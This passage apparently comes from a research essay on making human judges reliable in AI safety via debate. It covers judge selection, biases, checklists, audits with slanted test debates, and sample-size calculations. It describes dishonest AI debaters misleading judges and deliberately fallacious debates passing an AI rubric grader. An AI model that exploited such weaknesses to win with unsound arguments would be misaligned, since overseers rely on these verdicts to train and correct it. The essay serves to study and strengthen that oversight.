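Selecting good judges could help if some people are consistently better at judging than others. Michael and colleagues' two best judges judged 36 debates between them and were right every time. But if every judge had the same 84% chance of being right, someone who judged 18 debates would have a perfect record about 4% of the time. Among 19 such judges, we would expect nearly one perfect record by luck alone. A designer should therefore choose judges by their accuracy on one set of questions and then measure their accuracy on another.

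Khan and colleagues selected judges partly by how well they agreed with one another. This removes careless people, whose errors are scattered, but it doesn't reduce systematic errors, because judges who make the same mistake agree with each other.

Experience on its own is a poor substitute for training. In 2006, 252 trial judges in Florida took a three-question test that included the bat-and-ball problem. They averaged 1.23 correct answers, about the same as students at selective universities, and those with more years on the bench did no better. This may be because court judges seldom learn whether they were right. A judge who releases a defendant before trial, for instance, may never hear whether the person came back to court. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judicial decisions, lists experiments that found anchoring, framing effects and confirmation bias in jurors and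 professional judges.

Clear rules don't seem to be enough either, since loudness and pitch still predicted trained judges' scores at university debating tournaments. Feedback might work better than instructions. Michael and colleagues gave their judges feedback after every debate, but did not compare them with judges who received none.

### Checklists and scoring rubrics

Judges can use a checklist of points to consider before they decide, so that a first impression doesn't determine the verdict. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* suggests a checklist that covers the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments. It adds that such methods have made court judges more consistent with one another, but the legal research it cites proposes checklists without testing them.

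In that research, knowing how a case had ended changed what trial judges thought was predictable. The judges read about a prisoner's appeal, learned its outcome, and then said which outcome they would have predicted. Of those who learned that the appeal court had upheld the original decision, 81.5% said they would have predicted this, compared with 40.4% and 27.8% in the two groups who learned of other outcomes.

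In a second problem, judges decided whether the police had enough evidence to search a car. Of the judges who did not know what the search would find, 23.9% said yes, compared with 27.7% of those who knew that it had turned up drugs and a murder weapon. Chance could easily produce this difference.

The law on searches has detailed rules, which may have made the judges think more carefully. If so, a checklist might have a similar effect. But the first problem asked for a prediction and the second for a legal ruling, so the rules may not explain the difference. More direct evidence comes from medicine, where a computerised reminder system reduced the share of unsafe diagnostic assessments from 45.2% to 32.7%. But checklists can fail when people look at one or two items and ignore the rest.

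Competitive debate uses scoring rubrics, which list what judges should reward, but a speech can evidently meet a general standard of good debating and still mislead people. An AI graded every detective debate with a rubric adapted from a school debating format, and the researchers rewrote any debate in which either side failed. All 64 slanted debates eventually passed, including those with deliberate fallacies. The human judges did not use the rubric, so we don't know whether it would have helped them.

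A checklist for AI debates would probably need to be more specific. Judges could use it to note which verified quotation best supports the verdict, whether the other side answered it, and whether there is an explanation neither debater mentioned. They should do this before giving a verdict, because afterwards they may only look for reasons to justify it.

### How to audit the judges

A designer can combine these safeguards and still not know how well they work together. An audit measures this by mixing debates with known answers into the judges' ordinary work:

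1. Choose questions that the judges can't answer alone or recognise as tests.
2. Prepare two versions of each debate with the same evidence. In one, the honest debater has the slant. In the other, the dishonest debater has it.
3. Give each judge one version at random, and choose the speaking order at random too.
4. Record the verdict and the judge's stated probability that it is correct.
5. Compare accuracy between the two versions, then check whether stated probabilities match how often judges were right.

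Comparing the two versions matters because, as in the detective debates, average accuracy can stay the same while the slant changes many verdicts.

An audit should never score judges by how much their opinions swing. Suppose one protocol raises accuracy from 40% to 60% and another raises it from 85% to 88%. The first produces the larger swing, but the second gives better verdicts. Calibration needs a separate score because it can be poor even when accuracy is good. A judge who is right 70% of the time but always claims to be 90% sure has a Brier score of 0.25, the same as someone who always says 50%. If the judge claimed to be 70% sure instead, the score would improve to 0.21.

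When only one AI argues, accuracy can also make a protocol look better than it is, because a judge who trusts a usually truthful AI will usually be right. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes comparing the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after an AI has argued for it with the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after an AI has argued for that. A judge who believes everything assigns 100% both times, so the comparison shows no advantage for truth.

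For the same reason, an audit should include enough cases in which the AI is wrong. If a model is right 95% of the time, 1,000 of its answers contain only about 50 errors. Assigning it the wrong answer half the time, as in the experiments that Recchia and colleagues review, gives 500. In ordinary work, though, most answers would be correct, and AISI warns that people find it hard to stay alert for rare failures. An audit in which half the answers are wrong could therefore overestimate how often judges catch errors in practice.

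The test debates must also be representative. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a system in which an automatic check flags suspicious answers, and a judge reviews every flagged answer and a random share of the rest. Without the random share, errors that the automatic check missed would never reach the judge. Similarly, an audit that tested judges only on flagged answers would reveal little about how well they judge the others.

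### How many verdicts an audit needs

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which means a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of the expected size at the 5% significance level. When about half of the verdicts are right, the number needed in each of two groups is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d² ≈ 3.92 / d²,

where d is the difference in accuracy. The first two numbers come from the significance level and the power, and 0.25 is the variance of a verdict that is equally likely to be right or wrong.

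| What the audit compares | Difference (points) | Verdicts per group | Total verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted debates with plain ones | 8.6 | 530 | 1,060 |
| Slant on the right side with slant on the wrong side | 17.2 | 133 | 266 |
| The slant's effect with and without a safeguard that halves it | 8.6 | 1,060 | 4,240 |

The second comparison needs a quarter as many verdicts as the first because the difference is twice as large. If test debates make up 5% of the judges' work, they would reach 266 test verdicts after about 5,300 debates. At the detective study's maximum payment of $5 per judge, those 266 verdicts would cost about $1,330.

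Testing a safeguard takes far more verdicts because it requires four groups: the slant on each side, with and without the safeguard. The total is 4,240, more than 11 times the number in the detective study. This may be partly why there is so little direct evidence about individual safeguards.

Audits also become harder as protocols improve. If judges are right 88% of the time without a slant, an equally strong slant would move accuracy to about 91.2% on one side and 83.8% on the other. Detecting that gap would take about 310 verdicts per group instead of 133.

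These figures assume that the verdicts are independent. Ideally, an audit would use 133 different questions and have one person judge each version of each question. Using four questions and many judges, as the detective study did, would show the slant's effect on those four questions but give little evidence about its effect on others.

### Questions that nobody can check

The main limit of any audit is that it uses questions with known answers, while AI debate is meant for questions that nobody can check. Judges may get the audit questions right because they share knowledge or methods with the experts who wrote the answers. On questions where experts have no reliable method either, judges may make systematic errors that do not appear in the audit.

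Harder test questions can narrow this gap. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides correct and flawed solutions to difficult problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban. Experts checked the solutions and described or located many of the errors, so auditors can ask judges what is wrong with a solution as well as whether it is wrong. Some of the programming examples contain an argument whose conclusion, that a solution is wrong, is correct but whose reason is not. A judge persuaded by such an argument would reach the right verdict but might not on the next question.

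These answers can also help explain why accuracy falls on harder questions. Judges may be guessing more often, which weakens the training signal, or debaters may be winning with unsound arguments, which would reward dishonesty. A designer needs to know which is happening, because more verdicts would help with the first problem but could make the second worse.

An audit can also go out of date. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* warns that a judge's accuracy can drift as the AI systems adapt. Kenton and colleagues note that the theory of debate predicts accurate supervision only once the debaters have finished training on the judge's verdicts, whereas most experiments used debaters without such training. The audit should therefore use debaters from the latest stage of training and be repeated as training continues.

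Judges could give verdicts on questions that will be answered later, such as the result of an experiment that is still running, and researchers could score the verdicts once the answers are known. This is closer to the intended use, because nobody can look up or verify the answer at the time of the debate. But questions answered within months may differ from those that stay open for decades, and a developer may have to act on a verdict long before anyone can find out whether it was right.
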